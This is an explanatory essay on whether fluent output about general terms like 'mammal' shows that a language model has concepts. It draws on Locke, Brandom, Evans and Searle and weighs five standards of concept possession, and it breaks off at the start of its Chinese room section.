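# Whether fluent general language shows that a language model has concepts

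## General words, concepts and how a language model writes

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT do this well enough to define most terms a person might ask about, sort examples under them and describe things of that kind. A concept is whatever lets a thinker treat different things as instances of one kind or property and think about that kind. In people, these abilities and concepts usually go together, so someone who can explain what a mammal is almost certainly has the concept. Whether the same inference holds for language models is disputed. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe one camp that credits the models with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities and another that attributes their performance to shallow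 pattern matching.

A chatbot asked whether whales are fish may correctly reply that whales are mammals and, like other mammals, feed their young milk. This reply is general-category output, meaning text that applies a general term correctly, whether in a definition, a classification or a statement about a kind. Concept possession means having the concept, as opposed to producing the word for it. (Capitals name a concept, so MAMMAL is the concept and "mammal" is the English word.) The reply shows that the model can produce the word in the right place. The further question is how far it supports the claim that the model has MAMMAL.

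### Names, general terms and generic sentences

"Bucephalus" is the name of one horse, Alexander the Great's. "Horse" and "mammal" are general terms, which apply to any number of things. A learner can master a name by memorising which thing it refers to. Memorising examples is not enough to master "mammal", because a competent user has to apply the word to animals that no teacher pointed out.

General terms appear in sentences of different strengths. "All ravens are black" is universal, so one albino raven makes it false. "Ravens are black" is a generic sentence, a general statement that tolerates exceptions, and it remains true despite the albino. Whether people accept a generic sentence doesn't depend only on how many cases fit it. *Generic Generalizations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" though only about one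 tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed" though over ninety per cent of humans are. They also accept "ducks lay eggs", which is true only of mature females, but reject "ducks are female".

The whale answer mixes these strengths. "Whales are mammals" seems to be true only if every whale is a mammal. "Mammals feed their young milk" is like the sentence about ducks, because only mothers do the feeding. A reader can therefore conclude that any given whale is a mammal, but not that any given male whale gives milk. The two sentences have the same form, a bare plural followed by a verb. Someone who has the concept handles the difference in strength without noticing it, but a device that only replayed the sentences would never have to handle it.

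Words also don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. "Mammal" and the French "mammifère" are two words for one concept, and "seal" is one word for two (the animal and the stamp in wax). Both words and concepts differ from conceptions. A conception is the body of beliefs and examples that a thinker associates with a concept. A zoologist's conception of mammals includes egg-laying species and the bones of the middle ear, while a six-year-old's may consist of furry animals and a rule about milk. They can still genuinely disagree about whether a whale is a mammal, because both are thinking about the same kind of animal. So a gap or an error in what a model writes about mammals might reflect only a poor conception rather than a missing concept. Philosophers disagree about what having the concept requires beyond, or instead of, a conception.

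### Locke's parrots and Descartes's machine

The English philosopher John Locke addressed this problem in the seventeenth century. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, he observed that parrots can be taught to make distinct articulate sounds but are incapable of language. On his account, a parrot doesn't use those sounds as signs of ideas in its own mind. For a word to be general, speakers must also make it stand for a general idea. According to Locke, a child's first ideas are of particular people, the nurse and the mother. Later the child notices that many other things resemble them, leaves out what is peculiar to each, keeps what they share, and so forms the idea that goes with the word "man".

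Locke wrote that people learn many words before they have the ideas the words stand for, and so some adults as well as children "speak several words no otherwise than parrots do". He also described a child who has noticed nothing about gold except its bright yellow colour. The child says "gold" as readily as an adult who knows that the metal is heavy, fusible and malleable. The difference shows only in a new case, when the child sees a peacock's tail and calls the yellow in it gold.

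Descartes, writing earlier in the century in his *Discourse on the Method*, put more trust in conversation. He allowed that someone might build a machine that imitated human behaviour, including speech, but he could not conceive of one that would "give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest human being can. Millière and Buckner, who quote the passage, observe that language models now appear to challenge it, since they converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short controlled versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by their written replies. Even if the models have done roughly what Descartes thought no machine could do, Locke's question remains open, because he never took well-formed speech to be enough.

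### How a language model writes

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, which at the start is the same wherever the token occurs. The list then passes through a series of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for every token by mixing in information from other tokens, with more weight on those that matter more in the context. In "The whale surfaced because it needed air", attention can carry information from "whale" to "it". After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one:

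P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. To write a paragraph about whales, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and score its predictions. The usual score, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text reads "Whales are mammals" and "mammals" is a single token. If the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and if it gave it 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower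 the loss, without anyone entering a rule about mammals.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on examples of prompts with good responses, then adjusting it towards the kind of response that human raters rank highest. The patient, teacherly manner of the whale answer comes in good part from post-training, so it is poor evidence about whether the model has the concept MAMMAL.

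The description above does not settle whether a language model has concepts. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot have concepts because it only predicts tokens. Post-training optimises the model for more than prediction, and the objective that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system now does. Lowering the loss on sentences about animals might produce a table of stock phrases, or something that tracks the kinds of animals there are. The objective rewards whichever predicts better, so researchers have to examine the trained model to learn which one training produced.

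### The answer was in the text

The table of stock phrases is worth taking seriously because the text a model trains on is full of ready-made general statements. *GenericsKB* (Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark, 2020) collected such statements from about 1.7 billion sentences, most of them from a 2001 crawl of university websites. It used 27 hand-written rules to pick out generic sentences that make sense on their own. The rules kept about 3.4 million, or one sentence in 500. When two crowdworkers judged the same candidate and agreed, they accepted it as a useful general truth only about a third of the time. A stricter selection left some 775,000 sentences, and annotators judged 85 per cent of a sample from it to be useful general truths. The rules also excluded many good sentences, because they rejected any that began with "a" or "the", as "A whale is a mammal" does.

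Models now train on far more text than the generics project searched. The Allen Institute for AI, unusually, publishes all the training data for its OLMo family of models. For one version, the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which at roughly twenty tokens to the sentence is over a hundred times as much text as the project searched. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes an answer from OLMo and finds stretches of it that occur word for word in those documents. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool displayed training documents containing the same words.

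"Whales are mammals" would almost certainly turn up in the same way, probably many times and often just after the question whether whales are fish. A match shows only that the model could have copied the sentence, and Liu and colleagues warn users against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The absence of a match would also prove little, since the tool finds only identical wording and a model could have learned the fact from paraphrases. Asking a harder question helps less than one might hope. Quizzes often ask about the platypus, which is a mammal that lays eggs, and those quizzes are online with their answers.

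### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, what they can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without the competence, while one who knows the subject but panics performs badly despite having it.

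A model can succeed without competence in two main ways. One is contamination, where the test questions, or material close to them, were in the training text. OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tracing tool found one line of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, verbatim in the post-training data. The match does not prove that the model copied the line, since most people who solved the problem would write something similar, but it does make the right answer weaker evidence of competence. The other way is to rely on a surface pattern that happens to go with the correct answers. Suppose a quiz asks which animals are mammals, and all the mammals in it are farm animals and all the other animals are insects. A model could score full marks by saying yes to any animal whose name often appears near "fur" or "milk".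 It would start to make mistakes if the quiz added the milkfish, which is a fish, and the hairy caterpillar. Millière and Buckner report that the success of language models is often brittle in this way, and that superficial changes to the phrasing or structure of a task can be enough to make performance collapse.

Failure on a test is also uncertain evidence, because the test may require something besides the competence it is meant to measure. In 2024 work discussed by Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank tested models on grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and requiring the answer 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each sentence, without asking the question. The second method often gave better results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about base models, which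 may be unable to reply in the format a test requires but still reveal the relevant competence in the probabilities they give to alternative completions. A base model that does badly on a multiple-choice test of the concept MAMMAL might therefore still give "whales are mammals" a much higher probability than "whales are fish".

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. One experimental model can run its internal steps a variable number of times before answering. It was asked what was too big when someone bought larger jars to hold glow sticks, and it favoured "jars" after a few steps but "glow sticks" after more. Two mechanisms may also interfere with each other. Small models trained on a type of arithmetic can develop a general method for it but keep making errors for a while because of answers they memorised earlier.

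Comparisons between models and people can be unfair. In one study of deeply nested sentences, humans did better than the models, but only the humans had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen first gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as the humans or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard: evaluators expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before they call it competent, but excuse the mistakes that people make.

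This reasoning could be used to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf propose a limit, which is that a failure can be set aside only if its cause lies in parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. That can be hard to establish. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter-string analogies when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the models did worse because the scrambled version required counting, which they were bad at, and not because they lacked a capacity for analogy. An explanation of this sort is a conjecture until someone removes the extra demand and shows that the failure disappears, as Hu and Frank did for grammar.

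### Four explanations of one answer

The whale answer, then, has several possible explanations:

1. The model has stored the sentence or a near copy, and reproduces it.
2. The model has picked up surface cues, such as how often "whale" and "mammal" occur together, and the cues happen to give the right answer here.
3. The model has learned something broader, which works for cases that resemble its training text and gives out beyond them.
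4. The model has MAMMAL, and answers as it does for that reason.

Memorisation cannot explain everything a model writes. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models' capacity to memorise is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. Memorisation may still explain this sentence, which is short and very common. Better-informed sceptics favour the third explanation. They say the model interpolates, meaning that it succeeds on cases similar to many of its training examples but does not reliably extrapolate to cases unlike them.

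More than one of the four explanations can be true at once. A zoologist may recite a definition of "mammal" learned by rote at school and also have the concept, so finding the source of a sentence does not rule out the concept. All four explanations also lead one to expect the whale answer, so that answer is only very weak evidence for one over another. An evaluator has to find questions on which the explanations predict different answers, just as the peacock's tail helped distinguish between explanations of the child's use of "gold", and then judge how probable the model's actual answer is under each explanation.

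## What it takes to have a concept: the standards a judge can apply

An evaluator has to decide what having MAMMAL involves before estimating how probable the whale answer would be if the model had it. Philosophers and psychologists have developed several standards, mostly for animals, infants or adult speakers, and five of these bear on language models. To have a concept, a thinker may have to sort things correctly, carry an internal state that stands for the kind, draw the right inferences, recombine the concept with others, or answer to other people for what it says. An ordinary adult meets all five for MAMMAL, so nobody has to choose between them. A language model might meet some and fail others, in which case whether it counts as having MAMMAL depends on which standard the evaluator uses.

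### Sorting things, and catching one's own mistakes

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to pick out photographs containing people. They showed pigeons hundreds of colour slides, and pecking earned food only when the slide showed a person. The people were of all ages, some near and some far away, and often half hidden behind a tree or a car. The pigeons came to peck much faster at slides with people, including slides they had never seen before. Herrnstein and Loveland took this as evidence that the pigeons had a concept of a person.

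Their conclusion is natural if a concept is what lets a thinker treat different things as instances of one kind. The new slides matter because a pigeon can't have memorised the right response to them. Sorting also requires no language, so researchers can test for it in any creature that can peck, point or press a lever.

But a creature can sort well by a property other than the one it seems to be tracking. Colin Allen and Marc Hauser made this point in 1991 with ants. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which a decaying corpse gives off. If an experimenter dabs the acid on a living ant, they carry that one out too, even though it is still moving. Although ants in an undisturbed nest separate the dead from the living very reliably, nothing in their behaviour suggests a concept of death. The pigeons might likewise have been responding to some patch of colour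 or texture that people in photographs usually have.

Allen proposed a stricter standard in 1999. A creature has a concept of a kind of thing if it systematically tells some instances from non-instances, detects some of its own errors, and learns to do better as a result. The ants fail because they have nothing to check the smell against. A creature that notices its own mistake must understand, to some extent, the difference between looking like a member of the kind and being one. The standard requires a creature to detect only some of its errors, so people can meet it even though most of them make some mistakes for years without noticing (plenty of adults think that spiders are insects).

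To have the concept MAMMAL, a thinker would have to sort animals it had never met, including ones whose looks mislead, and sometimes correct itself. For example, someone might class the pangolin as a reptile because it has scales, then learn that it suckles its young, reclassify it as a mammal, and trust scales less the next time. A text-only chatbot sorts names and descriptions, and for most animals its training text will have supplied the class along with the name. It will also readily apologise when a user tells it that it has made a mistake, but this is poor evidence that it can detect errors, because the user pointed out the mistake and the chatbot may apologise even when its answer was right.

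### An internal state that can be wrong

The ants show that correct sorting can have more than one inner cause. Many cognitive scientists think a concept is a particular kind of inner cause, a mental representation. On this view, MAMMAL is a physical state of the thinker that refers to mammals and plays a part in thoughts about them. If someone sees a spout at sea, thinks a whale is there and concludes that it has come up to breathe, one such state causes the next. The same MAMMAL state can be used in remembering, planning and talking, which would explain why a person who learns a new fact about mammals can use it in all three.

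To represent mammals, a state must be able to be wrong about them, so correlating with mammals is not enough. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but a tree with a missing ring has not made a mistake about how old it is, whereas a person who sees a shark's fin and thinks "dolphin" has made a mistake. It is hard to say what makes a representation wrong, and Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this problem. Suppose that a state of someone's brain turns on for mammals and also, in poor light, for the occasional shark. We could say that it stands for mammals and is sometimes in error, or that it stands for mammals-or-sharks-in-poor-light and is always correct. The record of when it turns on fits both descriptions.

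Ruth Millikan's answer is that the state stands for whatever it had to match, over its history, for the behaviour it guides to succeed. If a hunter's state led to warm pelts because it matched mammals, then sharks never contributed to its success, and it is an error when a shark triggers the state now. Other philosophers prefer other answers, but any answer has to go beyond a list of the occasions when the state appears.

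Representation alone can also be too weak a standard for having a concept. English speakers hear the difference between the sounds of "r" and "l", so something in them must represent it, but a speaker can hear the difference without being able to think about the sound "r". Defenders of the representational view therefore usually add that a concept must be available for deliberate thought and must combine with other concepts in such thought.

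To decide whether a model has the concept MAMMAL, a judge would look for an internal state that is present whether the text is about whales, bats or "warm-blooded animals that suckle their young". The model would have to use that state in working out its answers, and it would be an error for the state to turn on for a milkfish. A model could write a correct sentence about whales using either such a state or a store of phrases, so the evidence has to come from inside the model.

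### What follows from calling something a mammal

In his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom compares a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red with a person who makes the same report. The parrot may respond to the same things with the same sounds, and just as reliably. But only the person understands what follows from the report, such as that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green. So on Brandom's account the parrot has no concept of red. Locke described a different failing, that the parrot has no idea in its mind for the sound to stand for.

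Brandom builds on Wilfrid Sellars, who held that description depends on inference. Sambrotta's *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023) quotes Sellars as writing that words describe objects, rather than "merely label" them, only because they place the objects "in a space of implications". Brandom goes further and identifies an expression's content with its inferential role, meaning what supports a claim that uses it and what follows from that claim. His *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015) traces the idea to the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege held that "the Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and its passive version have the same conceptual content, because any conclusion that follows from one, given some further premises, also follows from the other. Brandom's lecture slides *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* (2025) take the same view of content.

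According to Brandom, claims bear on one another in three basic ways. Someone who says that an animal is a whale is committed to its being a mammal, whether she knows it or not. If she finds that an animal has fur, she gains some entitlement to say that it is a mammal, though she could still be wrong. And if she says that it is a mammal, she can't also be entitled to say that it is a fish. To have the concept MAMMAL by this standard, a thinker has to respect many such connections, including ones that nobody has spelled out for it.

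*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) takes up Sellars's example "it is an apple, so it is a fruit", which he regarded as a good inference as it stands. A logician might object that it is incomplete without the premise that all apples are fruits, but on Sellars's view someone can accept it without first working through a syllogism. He called such inferences material because they depend on what words like "apple" and "fruit" mean, whereas a formal inference holds whatever the words in it mean.

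Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), tried to make this kind of standard exact. For each concept he wanted a possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must be disposed to do in order to have it. The concept AND gives the neatest case. A thinker has it if she finds the following steps compelling, without needing any further reason for them:

- from *p* and from *q*, to "*p* and *q*"
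- from "*p* and *q*", to *p*
- from "*p* and *q*", to *q*

Nobody has a list like this for MAMMAL, and there may not be one. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this problem for inferential-role theories in general. Someone who infers "dangerous" from "brown cow" may be right about the local cows, but danger isn't part of what "brown" or "cow" means. Inferential-role theorists therefore have to say which inferences belong to a concept and which merely reflect the thinker's beliefs. If all of them belong, a zoologist and a six-year-old don't share the concept MAMMAL and can't really disagree about whales. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no principled way to draw this line, because people could give up even the claims that seem true by meaning alone. The history of zoology gives him some support. Before the platypus was known, "it is a mammal, so it doesn't lay eggs" looked as safe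 as any inference about mammals. After a zoologist confirmed in 1884 that the platypus lays eggs, naturalists dropped the inference but kept the same concept.

Despite this problem, an evaluator can ask for many of the important inferences without fixing an exact list. Tyler Burge described a man who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, though arthritis is a disease of the joints. The man draws a wrong inference about the disease, but he still has the concept, in part because he accepts correction from his doctor. The evaluator would then look for a reasonable range of inferences and some readiness to revise them.

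Unlike the parrot, which can detect red things but infer nothing, a chatbot that writes "whales are mammals" will also write, if asked, that whales breathe air, have warm blood and are not fish. Philosophers who defend language models against the charge of parroting rely heavily on this kind of inferential connection. But a model trained only on text has never seen anything red. Arai and Tsugawa point out that this matters for Brandom's own version of the view, which they call strong inferentialism, because it also counts the circumstances in which a speaker properly applies a word, including what the speaker perceives. A text-only model could satisfy only "hyper-inferentialism", which counts only connections among sentences. A model that also takes in images might satisfy the strong version. In either case, the evaluator still has to find out whether the model draws the inferences or recites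 the conclusions, which are as common in its training text as "whales are mammals".

### Combining the concept with others

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his generality constraint, anyone who can think "*a* is F" and "*b* is G" can also think "*a* is G" and "*b* is F". For example, a person who can think that whales are mammals and that trout are cold-blooded can also think that trout are mammals and that whales are cold-blooded. Both of the new thoughts are false, but a person must be able to think them to believe, doubt or reject them.

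Evans's reason was that a thought is built from separate abilities. Thinking that whales are mammals requires the ability to think about whales and the ability to think about being a mammal, and each should be usable in other thoughts. Someone with concepts of 40 kinds of animal and 25 properties can combine those 65 concepts into 40 × 25 = 1,000 thoughts. A creature that had to acquire each thought whole would have to learn 1,000 separate things. It might know that whales are mammals but be unable to wonder whether trout are.

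Evans didn't require combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is a prime number". That exception is doubtful, because an absurd sentence can have definite consequences. If Caesar is a prime number, then he is greater than one. People use such consequences to interpret metaphors like "life's but a walking shadow", which is just as absurd if taken literally.

The main objection to the constraint is that hardly any animal could meet it. A monkey may be able to recognise any member of its troop as the mother of an infant, yet be unable to combine motherhood with most of the other things it can recognise. In a 2009 paper, Elisabeth Camp distinguished weaker and stronger ways of meeting the constraint. A creature meets it weakly if it recombines its abilities systematically, even if only in response to what is in front of it. To meet it strongly, the creature must also be able to entertain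 many of the new combinations when the things they concern are absent, as a person does when planning. Camp reserved the word "concept" for creatures that can do this.

Some philosophers would attribute concepts to many more animals. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, separates several versions of the constraint, dismisses some as badly motivated, and argues that invertebrates satisfy the rest. He does not count everything that looks like a concept as one. The Australian digger wasp builds a tower over her nest hole and stops when it is three of her own body lengths high. Her measuring may be only a step in a building routine, and she would have the concept THREE BODY LENGTHS only if it were a component of her thoughts. Honeybees are better candidates. A returning forager's dance indicates a direction and a distance, and a bee can combine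 many directions with many distances, for nectar, water or a new nest site. Bees can't combine these with everything else they can represent, but it isn't obvious why a thinker should need every combination, since some recombination is enough to show that the parts are separate. Carruthers even suggests that much distinctively human thinking amounts to "mere faux-thoughts" compared with the thinking that people share with other animals.

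For MAMMAL, the constraint would require a thinker to combine the concept with subjects it has never seen paired with it, to deny that something is a mammal, and to suppose that trout are mammals and work out what else would change. Writing the sentences is not enough, because a program with a list of nouns, a list of predicates and one rule of grammar could print all 1,000 sentences about the forty animals without thinking. Camp's stronger version also works poorly as a test here, because it is meant to test whether a creature can think about things that are not in front of it, and a model that takes in only text never has a whale in front of it. The useful evidence is whether "mammal" makes the same contribution in an unfamiliar combination as in a familiar one, and testing that takes questions designed for the purpose.

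### Being answerable for what one says

Many people tend to infer "fish" from "lives in the sea". If that is a mistake, the word has a correct use that their habits don't determine. Brandom looks for the correct use in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons, so for him having a concept takes more than drawing the right inferences. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* and several other works in this dispute use Sellars's phrase "the logical space of reasons". *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) quotes the passage where Sellars wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it in that space, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says". Brandom applies this thought about knowledge to having concepts at all.

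Brandom holds that a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment. She becomes responsible for what follows from the claim and has to give reasons for it if someone properly asks. *Inferentialism Normative Pragmatism* (Brandom 2018) describes understanding another person's claim as knowing what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out. Speakers keep track of all this for one another, much as players keep score. If Ana says that the animal on the beach is a whale, Ben counts her as committed to its being a mammal. If she adds that it is a fish, he takes her to have lost her entitlement to both claims until she gives one up. The content of a sentence is, roughly, the change that asserting it makes to the score.

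On this standard, a thinker has the concept MAMMAL only if others can hold it to the claim "that's a mammal". It must accept the claim's consequences, give reasons when challenged and withdraw the claim if those reasons fail. The standard's great strength is that it explains how a use of a word can be wrong, but it has the weakness of excluding a great deal. Herrnstein's pigeons and Carruthers's bees undertake no commitments, so on Brandom's view they don't have concepts. He calls the awareness that animals have "sentience" and conceptual understanding "sapience". Anyone who thinks that a chimpanzee or a ten-month-old has even a few concepts must reject answerability as a requirement.

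### The dispute over language models

Arai and Tsugawa find that Brandom's theory suits language models well. A model learns the inference from "apple" to "fruit" from the way people use the words, without programmers supplying rules of logic. They are also less troubled by the familiar brown cow objection, that the theory must separate what is true by meaning from what is true by fact. In training, a model processes "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, and no label marks one as a matter of meaning and the other as a matter of fact. But if Quine was right, there is no clean line between the two, so the model has not failed to learn one.

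They see a place for norms too, in post-training. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer. For each pair, training lowers this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Here *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the raters prefer "whales are mammals" to "whales are fish". If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version. Human judgements of better and worse therefore shape what the model writes. Arai and Tsugawa build on this to propose a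 consensus theory of truth for what language models write.

They offer inferentialism as an account of what a model's words mean and stay neutral on whether the model has mental content of its own, so a reader could accept their whole account and still deny that the model has the concept MAMMAL. They also acknowledge "significant tensions" between Brandom's philosophy and how the models process language.

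The article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that the models don't understand language because they take no part in the practices of commitment and assessment that give words their content. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, supports the article with an argument about rules that goes back to Wittgenstein. Brandom places rules in a practice where people treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect, which avoids two problems. If following a rule were just behaving in a regular way, whatever a system regularly did would be its rule, and no regular habit could be a mistake. If it meant consulting a statement of the rule at every step, the follower could still apply the statement wrongly, and so would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on. Sambrotta argues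 that language models conform to regularities in how people use words without following the rules.

Feedback from raters doesn't change his mind. On his account, correcting someone in the relevant sense means treating them as having made a commitment and as answerable for it. The loss above records only which of two answers a rater preferred. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly holds that models supply candidate moves in the game of reasons, and people decide what standing those moves have.

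The argument is strong as a claim about social standing but much weaker as a claim about what the model is capable of. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer about whales, a user may blame the company or herself for having trusted it, and it makes little sense to demand that the program take responsibility. On capability, Sambrotta says that training gives a model statistical associations and not a grasp of inferential norms. But in his 2023 paper he had argued, also following Wittgenstein, that following a rule isn't a matter of what goes on inside. If inner workings can't make something a rule-follower, it is hard to see how statistical ones could disqualify it. Concluding that a model grasps no norms because it learned statistically also comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe.

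Both sides can draw on Brandom's writings. He accepts, as a criterion of rationality, that we can map a group's noises onto our own language so that good inferences stay good. A language model's English maps easily onto ours. But Brandom adds that this is only a criterion, and that a full account must include commitments and entitlements. The model's sentences also come from a practice that people had already built, so an easy mapping is weaker evidence of rationality than it would be for strangers on an island.

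An evaluator can test one part of the dispute by holding a model to what it wrote and observing how it behaves. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, took a short answer from the chatbot Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and listed the commitments in it. He then moved the discussion into moral vocabulary and stipulated a finding that contradicted one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". The method is more useful than the result, since one answer from one model can't support much of a conclusion. An evaluator could use the same method with claims about mammals.

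### Whether the objection would exclude young children

A two-year-old who points at a cow and says "doggie" can't give a reason for the claim or say what follows from it, and adults don't hold her to it as they would another adult. If having a concept required being fully answerable for what one says, she would have no concept of dogs. That would be odd, because she can pick out dogs she has never met, expects them to bark, and will soon use the word correctly. It would also be hard to explain how she ever becomes answerable, since adults teach her by correcting her about dogs and cows.

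Sambrotta replies that children learn to speak inside a practice of correction and guidance, in which adults treat what a child says as right or wrong and the child adjusts. This more lenient reading requires only that the child is entering the practice, that adults treat her as a speaker, and that she is somewhat sensitive to their corrections. The two-year-old and the six-year-old with a rule about milk both qualify.

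But the lenient reading makes it harder to deny that language models have concepts, because users often correct chatbots and the chatbots adjust. Williams and Bayne proposed in 2024 that the models make something like "proto-assertions", which would put them in an intermediate position like that of early language learners. Sambrotta rejects the comparison. He argues that a child partly grasps the norms of inference, while a model responds to norms about which words tend to occur together. This may be true, but it needs evidence. He holds that output alone can't establish understanding, and he distinguishes the model from the child mainly by how the model was trained, which doesn't show what the training produced.

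There are better reasons to distinguish a child from a chatbot. A child who hears on Monday that the animal is a cow usually remembers on Tuesday. A chatbot's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so a correction lasts only for that conversation unless the product saves a note of it. Praise and blame also mean something to a child. Sambrotta relies heavily on this point in a 2023 paper, arguing that nobody can hold present machines responsible because punishment and reward mean nothing to them, though he allows that future systems might be different.

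But neither difference has much to do with whether someone has the concept of a mammal. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting new memories, and within minutes he forgot most of what people told him. He still knew what ordinary words meant and could hold a conversation, and nobody concluded that he had lost his concepts. Praise and blame give people a reason to care about classifying whales correctly, but a person could stop caring and still know what a whale is.

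On the strict reading, the objection excludes small children along with the models. If the reading is loosened to include children, the objection excludes the models only if someone can show that they respond to correction in the wrong way. A follower of Brandom could accept the strict reading and say that the two-year-old has only the beginnings of the concept. For a judge who isn't committed to Brandom's theory, it makes more sense to treat answerability as a standard for being a responsible speaker, and to use the other four standards to decide whether the model can think about mammals.

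### Fluent output under each standard

The table shows how much an evaluator can establish from fluent output alone. Fluent output here means correct definitions, classifications and general statements in ordinary conversation. The evaluator asks no specially designed questions and does not examine the model's internal states.

| Standard | What it takes to have MAMMAL | What fluent output alone establishes |
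|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Sorting unfamiliar animals correctly, noticing some of one's own errors and improving | The model can sort the names of familiar animals. It might still fail on new ones or miss its own errors. |
| Representation | An internal state that stands for mammals, plays a part in the answers and can be wrong | Something in the model produces the right word. It could be a state that stands for mammals or a store of phrases. |
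| Inferential role | Drawing the main consequences of "mammal", recognising evidence for it and rejecting what it rules out | The model can state common consequences, which the parrot that says "red" can't. It might still fail to use them when nobody asks for them. |
| Recombination | Using MAMMAL in new combinations, where it makes the same contribution as in familiar ones | The model can write grammatical sentences that combine "mammal" with other words. A word list and a rule of grammar could do that too. |
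| Answerability | Standing by the consequences of a claim, giving reasons for it and withdrawing it when they fail | On the strict reading, nothing, because the standing depends on a social practice. On the lenient reading, very little until someone challenges the model. |

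## The Chinese room: whether any output could show understanding

The American philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer could answer every question as well as a person does and still understand nothing. Fluent conversation leaves open whether a chatbot meets most of the standards for having a concept, and if Searle is right, asking harder questions can't settle the matter. For example, no set of correct answers about whales and platypuses could show that a chatbot has the concept MAMMAL.

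### The man and the rulebook

Searle had in mind a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could use general information about restaurants to answer that he did not, although this is never stated in the story. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind.

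To test the claim, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. He can follow the rules because they identify the characters purely by shape. A third batch comes with rules for which characters to pass back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the characters he passes back answers, but he knows none of this. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the people outside get so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he understands, and to a reader outside both sets of answers look equally good. Yet he understands no Chinese, and a computer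 running the same program would have nothing that he lacks.

Suppose a slip comes in asking whether whales are fish. The man matches the characters by shape and hands back 鲸鱼是哺乳动物, "whales are mammals". A Chinese reader can see that the word for "mammal" means roughly "animal that suckles its young", and that the everyday word for "whale" ends, misleadingly, with the character for "fish". The man can see neither of these things, yet with a good enough rulebook he could write a thousand more true sentences about mammals.

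The man does have the concept MAMMAL, because he speaks English. Someone outside who read the slip and concluded that somebody in the room had the concept would be right only by luck, since the concept played no part in the answer. An evaluator therefore has to ask both whether a model has a concept and whether its answers come from it.

### The argument in premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the version that Searle published in 1984, which has three premises and a conclusion:

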